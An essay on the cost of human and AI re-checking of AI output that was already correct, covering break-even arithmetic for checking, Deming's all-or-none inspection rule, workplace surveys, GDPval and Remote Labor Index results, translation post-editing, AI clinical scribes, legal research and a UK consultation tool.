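# The cost of re-checking AI work that was already correct

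## What re-checking correct AI output means and how it is measured

People who use AI at work often check its output before relying on it. Accountants compare extracted figures with the original documents, programmers read generated code, and radiologists look at scans that software has already analyzed. When the AI is usually right, most of that effort goes to output that needed no change, and the share grows as the AI improves. The effort spent on correct output is hard to measure because checks that find no errors leave little record, and because nobody knows while checking which outputs are right.

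Suppose a clerk receives 100 figures that an AI system has extracted from supplier invoices. Two of the figures are wrong, but the clerk does not know this and so checks every figure against its invoice. Each figure is one *output*, a unit of AI work that someone can accept, correct or reject. The *accuracy*, written a, is the share of outputs that are correct, which is 0.98 here. The error rate is 1 − a, or 0.02.

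Suppose the clerk accepts 97 of the correct figures unchanged. Those are 97 *confirming checks*. The clerk changes the remaining correct figure because the invoice shows totals with and without tax, and the clerk picks the wrong one. This is a *false rejection*, as is throwing out a correct output or sending it for further investigation. The clerk notices one of the two wrong figures and passes the other. The *detection probability*, d, is the chance that a person who checks a wrong output notices the error. If the clerk catches half the wrong figures over many such batches, d is 0.5, but a single batch with two errors is too small to estimate d.

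Suppose each comparison takes one minute, the mistaken correction takes eight more, and repairing the real error takes five. The job then takes 113 minutes: 97 confirming correct figures, nine on the false rejection, two looking at the two wrong figures, and five on the repair. The *re-checking overhead* is the time or money spent on confirming checks and false rejections. Here it is 106 of the 113 minutes, not counting the trouble that the newly wrong entry will cause later.

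Confirming correct output, finding errors and repairing them are often counted together as "verification" or "rework", but they change differently as AI becomes more accurate. If a clerk checks 100 AI-produced figures, raising accuracy from 0.80 to 0.98 cuts the number that need repair from 20 to two. The clerk still makes 100 comparisons, and finds no error in 98 of them, up from 80. The combined total therefore doesn't show whether a firm needs a more accurate tool or a cheaper way to check the one it has.

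How checking time divides between finding errors and confirming correct work depends on what counts as one output. Suppose a one-page summary contains 30 figures and one is wrong. If the whole summary is one output, all the time spent reading it counts as finding an error, but if each figure is an output, nearly all of that time counts as confirming correct work. The sensible unit is the smallest piece that the checker can accept or reject separately, and anyone who reports an overhead has to state the unit used.

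In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had a small Claude model draft 20 briefs, each with nine figures from company filings, and had a larger Claude model review them. The reviewer had no information about the drafter's record. It looked up every line of all 20 drafts and corrected nothing, so every check confirmed work that was already correct. Drafting and review together cost 2.2 times as much as having the larger model write the briefs alone, and took 3.2 times as long. Neither method left errors in the briefs. Both multiples include the drafting, so they overstate the cost and time of the review alone, and they come from an AI reviewer rather than a human one.

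### What a confirming check buys

The clerk checked the figures to find out which were correct, and so could not have known in advance which ones to skip. For that reason, the 97 minutes were not all wasted.

One benefit of checking is assurance. Before the check, each figure had a 2% chance of being wrong. Afterwards, one of the 98 figures the clerk accepted is wrong, so the chance is about 1%. A clerk with a detection probability of 0.95 would reduce it to roughly 0.1% on average. The assurance depends on how well the person checks, and it is the same whether or not a given check finds an error.

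A check also makes someone responsible for the figure. If the supplier disputes a payment, a person who has seen the invoice can answer for the amount. *The Emerging Economics of Agentic AI in the Finance Function* (2026) is a brief that the market research firm IDC wrote for the accounting software company Sage. In interviews, Permenter and Bindels found that many finance leaders judge AI much as they would a junior colleague. These leaders consider it useful and fast, and they expect it to show its work.

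Lijo counted 140 briefs in which the drafting model made no error of its own, which puts its error rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence. This treats the briefs as independent, which is generous because they came from only 20 sets of filings. At the costs Lijo had assigned to lookups and missed errors, a full review was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong, so the review could have stopped. About 67 clean drafts would have been enough to show this. The first checks are the most informative. Twenty clean drafts bring the 95% upper bound on the error rate down to nearly 14%, whereas going from 140 to 160 lowers it only from 2.1% to 1.9%. A firm gets this benefit only if it writes the results down, and a record compiled by poor checkers is worth less than it looks.

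Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, define distrust as refusing to be vulnerable to a system's actions because one believes it may act against one's interests. Distrust therefore involves a belief, unlike a mere lack of trust. They call trust warranted when it results from the system's actual trustworthiness, and the same test works for distrust. A clerk who checks every handwritten invoice has warranted distrust if an extraction tool often misreads them. Checking each printed invoice three times is excessive if the tool has read thousands from the same supplier without a mistake and an error would cost a few pence.

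One person can hold both attitudes. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) argues that a user who understands a system may rightly trust it on the tasks it was trained for and distrust it on others. Peters (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, treats unwarranted disuse and overtrust as separate failures and argues that some distrust helps against both. The two failures probably don't do equal harm. In Lijo's model of checking, when errors are common and serious enough to be worth looking for, a checker who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is loses nearly five times as much as one who thinks it is ten times less reliable.

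A tool's accuracy alone isn't enough to tell whether distrust of it is reasonable or excessive. Permenter and Bindels report that 71.3% of finance leaders would veto an AI tool that was 99% accurate if it gave no trace of its reasoning. That could be quite reasonable for a ledger, since the tool would make about 100 errors in 10,000 entries, and if nothing indicated where they were, someone would have to check all 10,000. The veto would probably be excessive for a tool that sorts small expense receipts. The question, as they report it, doesn't specify the task or how serious an error would be, so the 71.3% could include any mixture of reasonable and excessive vetoes.

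### What the workplace surveys measured

Several companies published figures in 2026 on the time people lose to checking AI. The most quoted is from Workday (2026), which sells personnel and finance software. It announced in January that rework takes up nearly 40% of the time AI saves, and listed "verifying outputs" as part of rework. Hanover Research surveyed 3,200 people for Workday in November 2025. All of them used AI and worked full-time at organisations with at least $100 million in annual revenue.

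According to the methodology page of Workday's *Beyond Productivity*, respondents estimated the weekly time they spent "clarifying, correcting, or rewriting low-quality AI outputs received from others". Workday divided this by the time they thought AI saved them on their own tasks, using the midpoints of the ranges they selected, and got 37%. The figure therefore compares repair time with savings from different work. The question did not cover checking output that turned out to be correct, so the figure cannot be used to estimate how long that takes.

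Workday gives two versions of another figure relevant to confirmation. In one, 77% of a group of heavy users check AI output "with more rigor than human work"; in the other, 77% of daily users audit it with the same or more rigor. The difference matters because people who check AI output exactly as they checked their colleagues' work have taken on no extra checking per item.

Sage's figure comes closer to measuring checking alone. Sage (2026) reported in *Finance leaders demand AI transparency as 71% reject unexplained decisions* that finance professionals spend nearly 13 hours a week "reconstructing, validating, and defending AI outputs", with 48% spending 15 hours or more and 19% spending 30 or more. For the survey, IDC interviewed 2,275 senior finance decision-makers by phone in February 2026, at companies with 20 to 1,999 employees. According to Permenter and Bindels, the survey asked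 for hours spent "checking, validating, or reconfirming outputs generated by AI or automated systems". As worded, the question covers checking but not repair.

The 13-hour figure has three weaknesses. The term "automated systems" includes ordinary software that finance departments were reconciling long before they had AI. Permenter and Bindels concede that the answers "may reflect either individual or collective oversight effort", so the 13 hours might belong to one person or a whole team. And the respondents did not say how much of the output was correct. Sage also sells what it calls "glass box" AI as the remedy, which doesn't prove the figure wrong but is a reason to read the survey question before the headline.

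Other surveys openly combine the costs of checking and correction. *Research Finds 89% of Executives Say AI Boosts Productivity* (2026), from the document software company Foxit, draws on 1,000 office workers and 400 executives in the United States and Britain. The executives estimated that AI saved them 4.6 hours a week and that they spent 4 hours 20 minutes validating its output, which leaves a gain of 16 minutes. The office workers had a net loss of 14 minutes. A Foxit executive described the burden as review, fact-checking and correction together. If the executives overstated their savings by a tenth, their gain becomes a loss. Checking time is also subtracted twice for anyone who had already allowed for it when estimating the time saved. This mistake is easy to make, and Lijo withdrew an earlier benchmark partly because it added redone work that the recorded times already included.

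*Survey: 26% of AI Time Savings Is Spent Reviewing Output* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 300 owners and executives of small and medium-sized businesses spend 16 minutes of every hour of AI use reviewing, editing or fact-checking. That is about 26% of the time they use AI, not 26% of the time they save, as the headline has it. The people who reported the biggest savings also tended to report more reviewing. Careful review may increase savings, or using AI more may increase both.

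*37% of AI time savings eroded by need to review and revise*, in the trade magazine Accounting Today, also cites a survey of 1,150 American employees by the coaching company BetterUp and the Stanford Social Media Lab. Four in ten had received "workslop", AI-made work that looks finished but isn't, in the previous month, and they estimated that each instance took nearly two hours to deal with. Because workslop is defective by definition, this estimate excludes time spent checking work that was already correct. *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI*, in the same magazine, presents most of these results as evidence of one trend. The results all indicate that AI work creates further work, but they have different numerators and denominators, so averaging them would be meaningless.

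All of them also rely on memory, some more than others. People reporting hours of checking are recalling something that happened, but to report "time saved" they must guess how long the same work would have taken without AI, and people guess this badly. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 16 developers did 246 real programming tasks, each randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. The developers believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, when it had increased it by 19%. Their forecasts of how long individual tasks would take were moderately good, with correlations of about 0.6 with the actual times, but they misjudged the difference AI made.

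The slowdown is specific to the tools of early 2025. METR (2026), the research organisation behind the trial, later estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for returning developers and 4% for new recruits. Both intervals included zero, and METR thought the true gains could be much higher because the loss of certain developers and tasks from the experiment could have lowered the estimates. The misjudgement of time saved seems to be more general. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compared people's predictions for simple tasks with the results of participants who did the same tasks with or without AI, and the predicted savings in time and effort exceeded the measured ones. The Workday and Foxit results depend on estimates of time saved, so they are less reliable than Sage's count of hours.

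### What a measurement of the overhead needs

To measure re-checking, someone has to time the check of each output as it happens and log repair separately. Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings at a resolution of about ten seconds and found that developers with access to AI spent roughly 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, but that figure combines checking with repair. The developers also accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so a good part of the reviewing ended in rejection rather than confirmation.

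Timing the checks is not enough, because the checker's own log doesn't show which acceptances confirmed correct outputs and which missed errors. The clerk's log holds 98 acceptances and two changes. This clerk missed one error and introduced another, but a flawless check would have produced the same totals. Telling them apart requires a later record of which outputs were right. Lijo asks for a blind audit of the finished work, in which the auditor doesn't know whether AI was used. To calculate the overhead, the auditor must also score the AI's original outputs. If the auditor overlooks the same errors as the clerk, the clerk's detection probability will look better than it is.

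The last requirement is a comparison in which the AI's output is not checked. Trials such as the one by Becker and colleagues compare work with AI against work without it, which can show whether the tool saves time overall but not what the checking contributed. To measure that, a researcher needs to compare the same kind of output with and without checks, counting the time spent and the errors that remain in each case. Where unchecked output could hurt someone, the researcher can withhold it from use and have the auditor score it. Timed studies in breast screening and code review meet some of these requirements, and the workplace surveys meet none.

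## The arithmetic of checking every output

A firm can work out whether checking every output is worth the money if it knows its AI's accuracy a, the probability d that the checker detects an error, the cost c of checking one output, the cost f of repairing an error the checker finds, and the loss L from an error that gets through.

If nobody checks, an output costs the firm (1 − a) × L on average, since only wrong outputs do damage. If someone checks, the firm pays c every time. For a wrong output it also pays f when the checker notices the error and L when the checker doesn't, so the average cost is c + (1 − a) × (d × f + (1 − d) × L). Subtracting one average from the other shows that checking pays when

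(1 − a) × d × (L − f) > c

A caught error saves L − f rather than the whole of L, because the firm still has to repair it.

Suppose an AI system drafts price quotations. Checking one costs $5, and the checker notices 80% of errors. Correcting a wrong quotation costs $20, while one that reaches a customer costs $500, so each error caught saves $480. Checking every quotation saves money only if the error rate is above 5 / (0.8 × 480), or 1.3%. At 98% accuracy, 1,000 quotations contain 20 errors. The checker catches 16 of them, which saves $7,680 for $5,000 of checking. At 99% accuracy, the checker catches eight of 10 errors, which saves $3,840, less than the $5,000 spent on checking.

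A worse checker raises the break-even error rate. If d is 0.5, the break-even rate is 2.1%, so checking every output loses money at 98% accuracy, where the error rate is 2%.

L, the average loss from an undetected error, matters more than any of the other numbers, and it is usually the one the firm knows least about. At 99% accuracy, checking every output pays if L is above $645, and at 99.9% it pays if L is above $6,270. Because L is an average, a few very expensive errors can account for most of it. If one undetected error in 100 costs $50,000 and the other 99 cost $500 each, L is $995, which is high enough for checking everything to pay at 99% accuracy.

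### The cost of finding one error

The same quantities give the checking time per error found, which is c / ((1 − a) × d). With five-minute checks and a d of 0.8, finding one error takes 62.5 minutes at 90% accuracy, 625 minutes at 99% and 6,250 minutes at 99.9%. At 99.9%, the checker spends 104 hours, or more than two and a half working weeks, checking 1,250 outputs.

Checking 10,000 outputs takes 50,000 minutes at each accuracy level, but it corrects 800 errors at 90% accuracy, 80 at 99% and eight at 99.9%. These figures assume that checkers always catch 80% of errors (d = 0.8). Detection tends to fall as errors become rare, so the true cost per corrected error at high accuracy is probably higher.

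Checking saves money when the cost per error found is less than L − f. This version of the rule is often easier to use, because a manager can ask whether catching one more wrong quotation is worth $625 without estimating an error rate and a saving separately. In the example, catching one is worth $480, so checking loses money.

### When checkers spoil correct work

So far the checker has only ever touched wrong outputs. Suppose the checker also rejects a share r of the correct ones, and each false rejection costs h. The condition becomes

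(1 − a) × d × (L − f) > c + a × r × h

How much this matters depends on h. If the checker wrongly queries 1% of correct quotations and each query wastes $20 of someone's time, the break-even error rate rises only from 1.30% to 1.35%. If the checker instead replaces a correct price with a wrong one that goes out to the customer, h is $500 and the break-even rate nearly doubles to 2.6%, so checking every quotation loses money at 98% accuracy.

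Checking can also add more errors than it removes. Let a be the system's accuracy, r the share of correct outputs the checker rejects, and d the share of wrong outputs the checker fixes. If every false rejection turns a correct output into a wrong one, the checker adds a × r errors per output and removes (1 − a) × d, so checking makes the work worse when r is greater than d × (1 − a) / a. With d at 0.8, that limit is 1.6% at 98% accuracy, 0.8% at 99% and 0.08% at 99.9%. A checker who spoils 1% of correct outputs therefore improves the work of a 98% accurate system but worsens the work of a 99% accurate one.

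The clerk who checked the 100 invoice figures was right at the limit, where checking introduces as many errors as it corrects. The batch started with two wrong figures. The clerk corrected one, missed the other and introduced a new one, so after 113 minutes there were still two.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

Factories faced the same decision about incoming parts long before AI. W. Edwards Deming's *Calidad, productividad y competitividad*, the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*, compares k1, the cost of inspecting one part, with k2, the cost of dismantling, repairing and retesting a product that failed because of a defective part. Inspecting no parts is cheapest if the average share of defective parts is below k1/k2, and inspecting all of them is cheapest if it is above. This is the break-even rule with c = k1 and L − f = k2, assuming that inspection catches every defect and never rejects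 a good part.

Inspecting a random share of the parts is never cheaper than the better of inspecting all or none, because every part taken at random offers the same expected gain or loss from inspection. If inspecting one part loses money on average, inspecting half of them loses half as much as inspecting them all, which is still worse than inspecting none. Inspecting only some parts can do better only if someone can tell in advance which ones are more likely to be bad.

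Deming describes a television manufacturer that tested every incoming integrated circuit at 30 cents each. Replacing a defective circuit later cost about $30, so testing them all would save money only if more than 1% were defective. The actual rate was one or two in 10,000, or about 0.015%. After subtracting the replacement costs it avoided, the testing wasted 29.6 cents per circuit, or $17.76 for a set with 60 circuits, which was nearly a tenth of the manufacturing cost. The engineer in charge tested every circuit because the supplier lacked the equipment for such strict tests.

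Deming also describes a bank where a check cost 25 cents, correcting a mistake later cost $500, and about one transaction in 1,000 was wrong. The break-even error rate was one in 2,000, so here checking everything would have saved money if the checks caught every error. But Deming adds that a checker of such work may find only half the errors, or two-thirds at best. If the checker finds half, the break-even rate rises to one in 1,000, about the bank's error rate, and checking no longer saves anything. His remedy was to have two people do the calculation separately and let a machine compare the results.

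SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) lists four assumptions behind the rule: the analysis covers one kind of part, the firm tests the final product before it leaves, a defective part always makes the product fail while a good one never does, and replacement parts are available. The rule also assumes that the process is in statistical control, meaning that the defect rate varies only randomly around a stable average. Papadakis, a supervisor of quality systems, applied the rule to several manufacturing cases and found that practice agreed with it. Deming's longer-term aim was to improve the process until inspection could stop. In several of Papadakis's cases, that didn't happen over a long period, and full inspection stayed necessary indefinitely.

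AI output fits some of these assumptions badly. A factory's final test exposes every bad part, whereas a wrong figure in a report may be found only when a customer complains, or never. Deming thought the business lost through dissatisfied customers could be enormous and was impossible to estimate, which makes it hard to put a number on L. The assumption of a stable error rate is also doubtful, because a vendor that replaces its model has in effect changed the supplier, and the old rate may not carry over.

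Even under an "inspect none" policy, Deming wanted the buyer to keep examining incoming material, perhaps skipping some lots, and to compare the results with the supplier's records. When the defect rate was close to break-even, so that inspecting everything or nothing cost about the same, he preferred to inspect everything because that built up information fastest.

### Trying the model first and redoing the failures

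The break-even rule applies only to deciding whether to check work the AI has already done. A professional who is still deciding whether to use AI can also do the job unaided. *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), estimated how using AI compares with working unaided. Its 220 tasks came from 44 occupations and included preparing spreadsheets, presentations and reports. Experts in each occupation compared a model's finished work with a human professional's, without being told which was which.

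In the simplest version of their calculation, a professional gives the task to the model, reviews the result and, if it isn't good enough, does the whole task by hand. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's running time, R the review time, H the time a professional needs to do the task unaided, and w the share of tasks on which the model's work is good enough. H averaged 404 minutes, from the experts' own reports, which other experts checked. R averaged 109 minutes, which OpenAI's software recorded while experts graded the work.

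GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as the professionals if one counts only its running time, which implies about 4.5 minutes. Its w was 39.0%, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, only 1.12 times as fast as working unaided. With the older GPT-4o, which succeeded on only 12.5% of tasks, the professional would have worked at 0.87 times the unaided speed. Trying the model saves time only if w is greater than (M + R) / H, which was 28% for GPT-5.

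Patwardhan and colleagues also considered a professional who keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough. The expected time is then (M + R) / w, and GPT-5's advantage rises to 1.39-fold. They think this understates the advantage, since people improve their instructions between attempts and get quicker at reviewing. It may also overstate it, because it treats attempts as independent, and the model is more likely than average to fail a task it has already failed once.

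Both versions assume that the reviewer always recognises bad work, so d is 1. They also assume that all rejected work must be redone from scratch, but the study has some evidence against this. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts re-rate GPT-5's losing entries. In roughly 29% of the new ratings, the experts judged the work bad or catastrophic, and in about 23% they judged it better than the human's. In most of the rest, they judged it acceptable but weaker. Some of the 23% would be false rejections in practice, although the figure is about what ordinary disagreement between graders would produce. If the professional redid only the bad and catastrophic work, GPT-5's advantage would be about 2.2-fold.

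### Newer models and the ceiling

Models have since improved a great deal on these tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 equalled or beat professionals in 70.9% of comparisons, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5. Both figures include ties. The 39.0% for GPT-5 evidently does too, since OpenAI later reported that GPT-5 won or tied 38.8% of comparisons.

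The table applies the formula to these rates and the original times of 404 and 109 minutes. It leaves out the model's running time, on the assumption that the professional does something else while the model runs.

| Model | Work good enough | Human minutes per task | Speed compared with unaided work | Share of human time spent reviewing good work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 463 | 0.87 | 3% |
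| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 355 | 1.14 | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 227 | 1.78 | 34% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 170 | 2.38 | 54% |
| A perfect model | 100% | 109 | 3.71 | 100% |

Even if the model were instantaneous and never wrong, the professional would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each piece of work. The speed advantage therefore cannot exceed H / R, which is 404 / 109, or 3.7. Unaided work cost $361 per task and review cost $86, so costs cannot fall by more than a factor of 4.2.

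The last column shows that re-checking good work takes up a growing share of human time. With GPT-5, most of that time went on redoing failures, but with GPT-5.5, more than half goes on reviewing work that was already good enough. Halving the time spent reviewing GPT-5.5's work would now help almost as much as eliminating all its failures. Faster review would raise the advantage from 2.4-fold to 3.5-fold, and eliminating failures would raise it to 3.7-fold.

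These are rough estimates. OpenAI said only that GPT-5.2 was more than 11 times as fast as the professionals, so it may have taken as long as 37 minutes per task. If GPT-5.5 takes that long and the professional waits for it, its advantage is just under twofold. The estimates also depend on how ties are counted. GPT-5.2 clearly won only 49.8% of comparisons, and a professional who accepted only clear wins would get a 1.3-fold advantage from it.

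The 109 minutes may be the least reliable number. It comes from experts who were grading a task for the first time and had to read reference files and rank competing versions. Someone who had set the task would probably need less time to review the result, though someone legally responsible for it might need more. Human work often gets reviewed too, but Patwardhan and colleagues did not count that time. If that review also takes 109 minutes, the unaided route takes 513 minutes and the ceiling rises to 4.7. They also left out the consequences of catastrophic mistakes, which is how the second group of experts classified roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures.

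OpenAI's more recent announcements don't give a rate that fits the formula. The table in *GPT-5.6* (2026) has Elo scores, which rank models against one another, from an adapted version of GDPval. The tables in *GPT-6 Astra* have no GDPval result. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, found GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on the adapted version, so newer models don't always do better on these tasks. However well a future model scores, the advantage can't exceed 3.7 while the review takes 109 minutes.

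### Work that AI usually gets wrong

GDPval tasks come with precise instructions and all the necessary files. Results are very different on the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built from real freelance projects. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, the index contains 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, game development and video animation, and represents over 6,000 hours of professional work. An AI agent attempts each project from start to finish, and graders decide whether the result meets the standard a client would expect from a paid professional.

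When Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the index, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, which had equalled or beaten professionals on 84.9% of GDPval comparisons. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Even at a success rate of 41.3%, nearly six projects in ten fall short. If good and bad results take equally long to check, about 59% of the checking time goes to work that needs fixing or replacing, so most of it is not overhead. A reviewer who catches 80% of the failures finds one for every 2.1 projects checked, compared with one for every 125 outputs at 99% accuracy. A client would be foolish to skip the check, and the main expense is redoing the work.

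The projects average about 25 hours of professional work. If someone has to start from scratch whenever the AI fails, trying the AI first saves human time only when the review takes less than the AI's success rate multiplied by 25 hours. At a success rate of 41.3%, the reviewer can spend up to about ten hours on each project and still save time. At the October 2025 rate of 2.5%, the limit was 38 minutes.

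## What one check costs in different kinds of work

On GDPval, reviewing a piece of work took 27% as long as doing it unaided, but this share varies widely by type of work. A clerk can check a figure against an invoice in a minute, while an analyst who doubts a sales forecast may have to build another one.

### Why some answers are cheap to check

A check is quick when the evidence is at hand. If an extraction tool gives the page and line for each figure, a clerk only has to compare two numbers. If it gives only the figure, the clerk has to search the document first, which can take longer than the comparison. False statements can take the longest to check, because the checker may keep looking for evidence that doesn't exist.

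Some answers also require the checker to rebuild the reasoning behind them. According to Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, the reader of a scientific paper has to identify the claims, find the evidence for each, work out the unstated assumptions and judge whether the evidence supports the claim. The author knew how these parts fitted together, but prose leaves out many of the connections, so every new reader has to reconstruct them. Ma proposes publishing a "blueprint" alongside the paper, a graph that links each claim to its evidence and assumptions. If a blueprint takes the author five hours and saves each careful reader 30 minutes, it saves time overall only when there are more than ten such readers.

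Checking for omissions is harder than checking statements, because the time it takes depends on the length of the source rather than the length of the output. Suppose an AI system summarises a 200-page contract in ten statements, each with a page reference. Checking the statements might take 20 minutes, but checking that the summary hasn't left out an important clause means reading the contract, which is most of the work of writing the summary. Similarly, if AI has marked a scan as normal, the only way to confirm this is to examine the whole image.

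In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) models checking effort as proportional to the number of decisions in a task. Better AI can lower the effort per decision, but twice as much output still takes twice as much checking. Liang assumes this proportionality rather than deriving it, and makes an exception for work that a machine can check for correctness, such as formal proofs and code with good tests.

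### Translated sentences that need no change

Translation should be quick to check by these standards. The original sits beside the translation, sentence by sentence, so the translator doesn't have to search for evidence. Translators call checking and correcting machine translation *post-editing*.

In late 2018, 20 translators at the European Commission worked for a month with machine translation for half of each document and without it for the other half. When translators into Finnish left a machine-translated sentence unchanged, they spent 2.05 seconds per word on it, 34% of the time they needed to translate from scratch. Translators into French, who were still using an older type of system, spent 3.22 seconds per word, about half their time from scratch. So even flawless machine translation would have made the Finnish translators only about three times as fast.

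Those times come from the sentences that the translators left unchanged, which were only 6% of the Finnish machine translations and 8% of the French ones. These sentences averaged about ten words. Longer ones may well take more time per word to check, because they are harder to take in at a glance.

A check is much more likely to find nothing to change when the translation is better or the standard is lower. In the blind test reported in *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020), raters edited only 37 of 150 segments machine-translated from German into English, and they edited human translations even less often.

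Better machine translation doesn't reliably make post-editing faster. *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021) describes an experiment with more than 30 professional translators working from English into Czech. Translators made fewer changes to the output of better systems. But across all the systems, each extra point of BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a human one, was associated with 0.044 more seconds of work per word.

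*Is post-editing really faster than human translation?* (Terribile, 2023) used a translation company's records of 66 million words of human translation and nearly 24 million words of post-editing. The amount of editing did not predict speed well, as one would expect if post-editors spend much of their time reading and judging.

At that company, a second linguist revised every text after the first had finished. In the middle half of jobs, revisers of post-edited text covered 1,990 to 5,540 words an hour, while people translating from scratch covered 330 to 820. The second check therefore took 15–17% as long as translating, based on comparing the two lower speeds and the two upper speeds. The company's software discarded pauses of more than two minutes, so both speeds exclude time spent looking things up.

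Revision may also be fast because it is careless. Revisers worked 38% faster on post-edited text than on human translations, for the same pay and to the same quality standard. Terribile suggests that they may have taken post-editing less seriously or that the post-edited text may have been better to begin with, but the records can't show which.

The time saved over unaided work also varies. In *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021), post-editing raised translators' speed from 359 to 979 words an hour, so checking and correcting together took 37% of the unaided time. The Commission's Finnish translators, who had to edit nearly every sentence, gained only 14%.

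Some translation software doesn't record the time spent on confirming checks. Liu, Dai and Li (2025), in *Introducing Quality Estimation to Machine Translation Post-editing Workflow*, used a commercial platform that recorded time for a sentence only if someone edited it, so they had their 31 student translators type a "1" at the end of each sentence that needed no change. Without this workaround, a company's logs from the platform would show no time for confirming checks.

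### Clinical notes drafted by AI scribes

An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the note. The doctor then checks the draft, usually from memory, which is probably easy a minute after the patient leaves and harder at the end of a shift.

Murray, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, filmed nine family doctors in simulated consultations, with and without an AI scribe. Typing fell from 329 to 99 seconds per consultation. The headline result is a 69% reduction in documentation time, which includes typing, handwriting and pasting but not reading the draft. The time from the end of the conversation to the finished note rose from 155 to 209 seconds, although with nine doctors this could be chance (p = 0.06). Without a scribe, the doctors also typed for 194 seconds during the visit. Counting that typing,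 finishing the scribe's note took about 60% as long as writing one unaided.

In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, Tan, Rafi and colleagues (2026) had observers time 169 real consultations in Singapore by nine clinicians experienced with the scribe. Time at the computer, including reviewing, editing and transferring the note, fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient, but total time per patient barely changed. The clinicians spent 77% of the consultation looking at the patient, compared with 70% without the scribe, so a scribe can be worth having even if it saves little time.

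Larger studies based on computer records disagree about the saving:

- In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, clinicians typed 722 fewer characters per AI-assisted note. Yet among the 164 who wrote notes both ways, the median editing time was 19.2 minutes with AI and 18.4 without, which is no significant difference.
- *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* gives an average of 173 seconds of documentation per patient with a scribe and 254 without. After adjustment for differences between patients, the reduction was 28%.
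- *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* covers a group of 3,442 physicians. Time in notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per patient for scribe users, but it also fell from 5.0 to 4.7 for non-users, which leaves about 12 seconds for the scribe to explain.
- *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* cites a comparison of 8,581 clinicians in which those who adopted scribes spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours.

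None of these figures separates checking from correcting. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* estimates that just reading 248 AI notes at an average speed would take 3.1 hours, or 45 seconds each, compared with 13.9 to 17.4 hours to type the final notes. But *For the record*, a review of the technology, describes simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft, six times the estimated reading time.

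Omissions probably explain part of the gap. The emergency doctors added 18,140 words to their 248 drafts and deleted 2,274. Some of the additions may have been things nobody said aloud, such as what the doctor found on examination. But to notice that a symptom is missing from a draft, the doctor has to remember that the patient mentioned it. The review gives the same reason why omissions are hard to spot. It also reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, which is a reason to keep checking.

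### Legal research

A lawyer checking an AI system's citations has to establish that each case exists, that it supports the point it is cited for, and that no later court has overruled it. It takes a minute or so to confirm in a database that a case exists, but checking that it supports the point can mean reading a long judgment. These checks don't show whether the AI left out a case that goes the other way.

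In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), the legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj argues that any efficiency lawyers gain from AI creates a correspondingly greater need to check its output manually, so the net value is often negligible. He bases this on lawyers' duties rather than on measurements of how long checking takes. A lawyer must not mislead the court, and courts in Australia and elsewhere have reprimanded lawyers who filed false AI-generated material.

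One reply is that lawyers who find cases by hand also have to read them, so using AI doesn't add that work. Suppose a memo takes eight hours without AI: four to find the cases, two to read them and two to write. With an AI draft, the lawyer still spends two hours reading the cited cases but could save nearly six. If the lawyer also repeats the search in case the AI missed something, checking takes six hours and the lawyer saves two at most. Yuvaraj's conclusion is therefore much more plausible for a court filing, where a missed case could be disastrous, than for a first look at an unfamiliar question.

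*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in which law students did six legal tasks with Vincent AI, which retrieves real legal sources, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or without AI. Productivity rose significantly in five of the six tasks, by roughly 38–115% with Vincent AI and 34–140% with o1-preview. The times included whatever checking the students chose to do, so the trial gives some support to the view that AI saves time even when its work is checked. But some of the o1-preview work contained invented material, so the checking was evidently incomplete, and the students did not risk a judge's reprimand for errors. The gains might be a good deal smaller for a practising lawyer who checked everything.

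### Sorting responses to a public consultation

The UK government's Consult tool sorts written answers to public consultations into themes. In 2025 the government reported that Consult had sorted more than 50,000 responses to the Independent Water Commission's review in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.

Even so, 22 hours is only 1.6 seconds per response. If ten experts had each spent 22 hours, that would still be 16 seconds per response. The experts can't have read and judged every response, so the check was quick mainly because it covered so little. At a minute each, sorting all the responses by hand would take about 830 hours, and the check took less than 3% of that.

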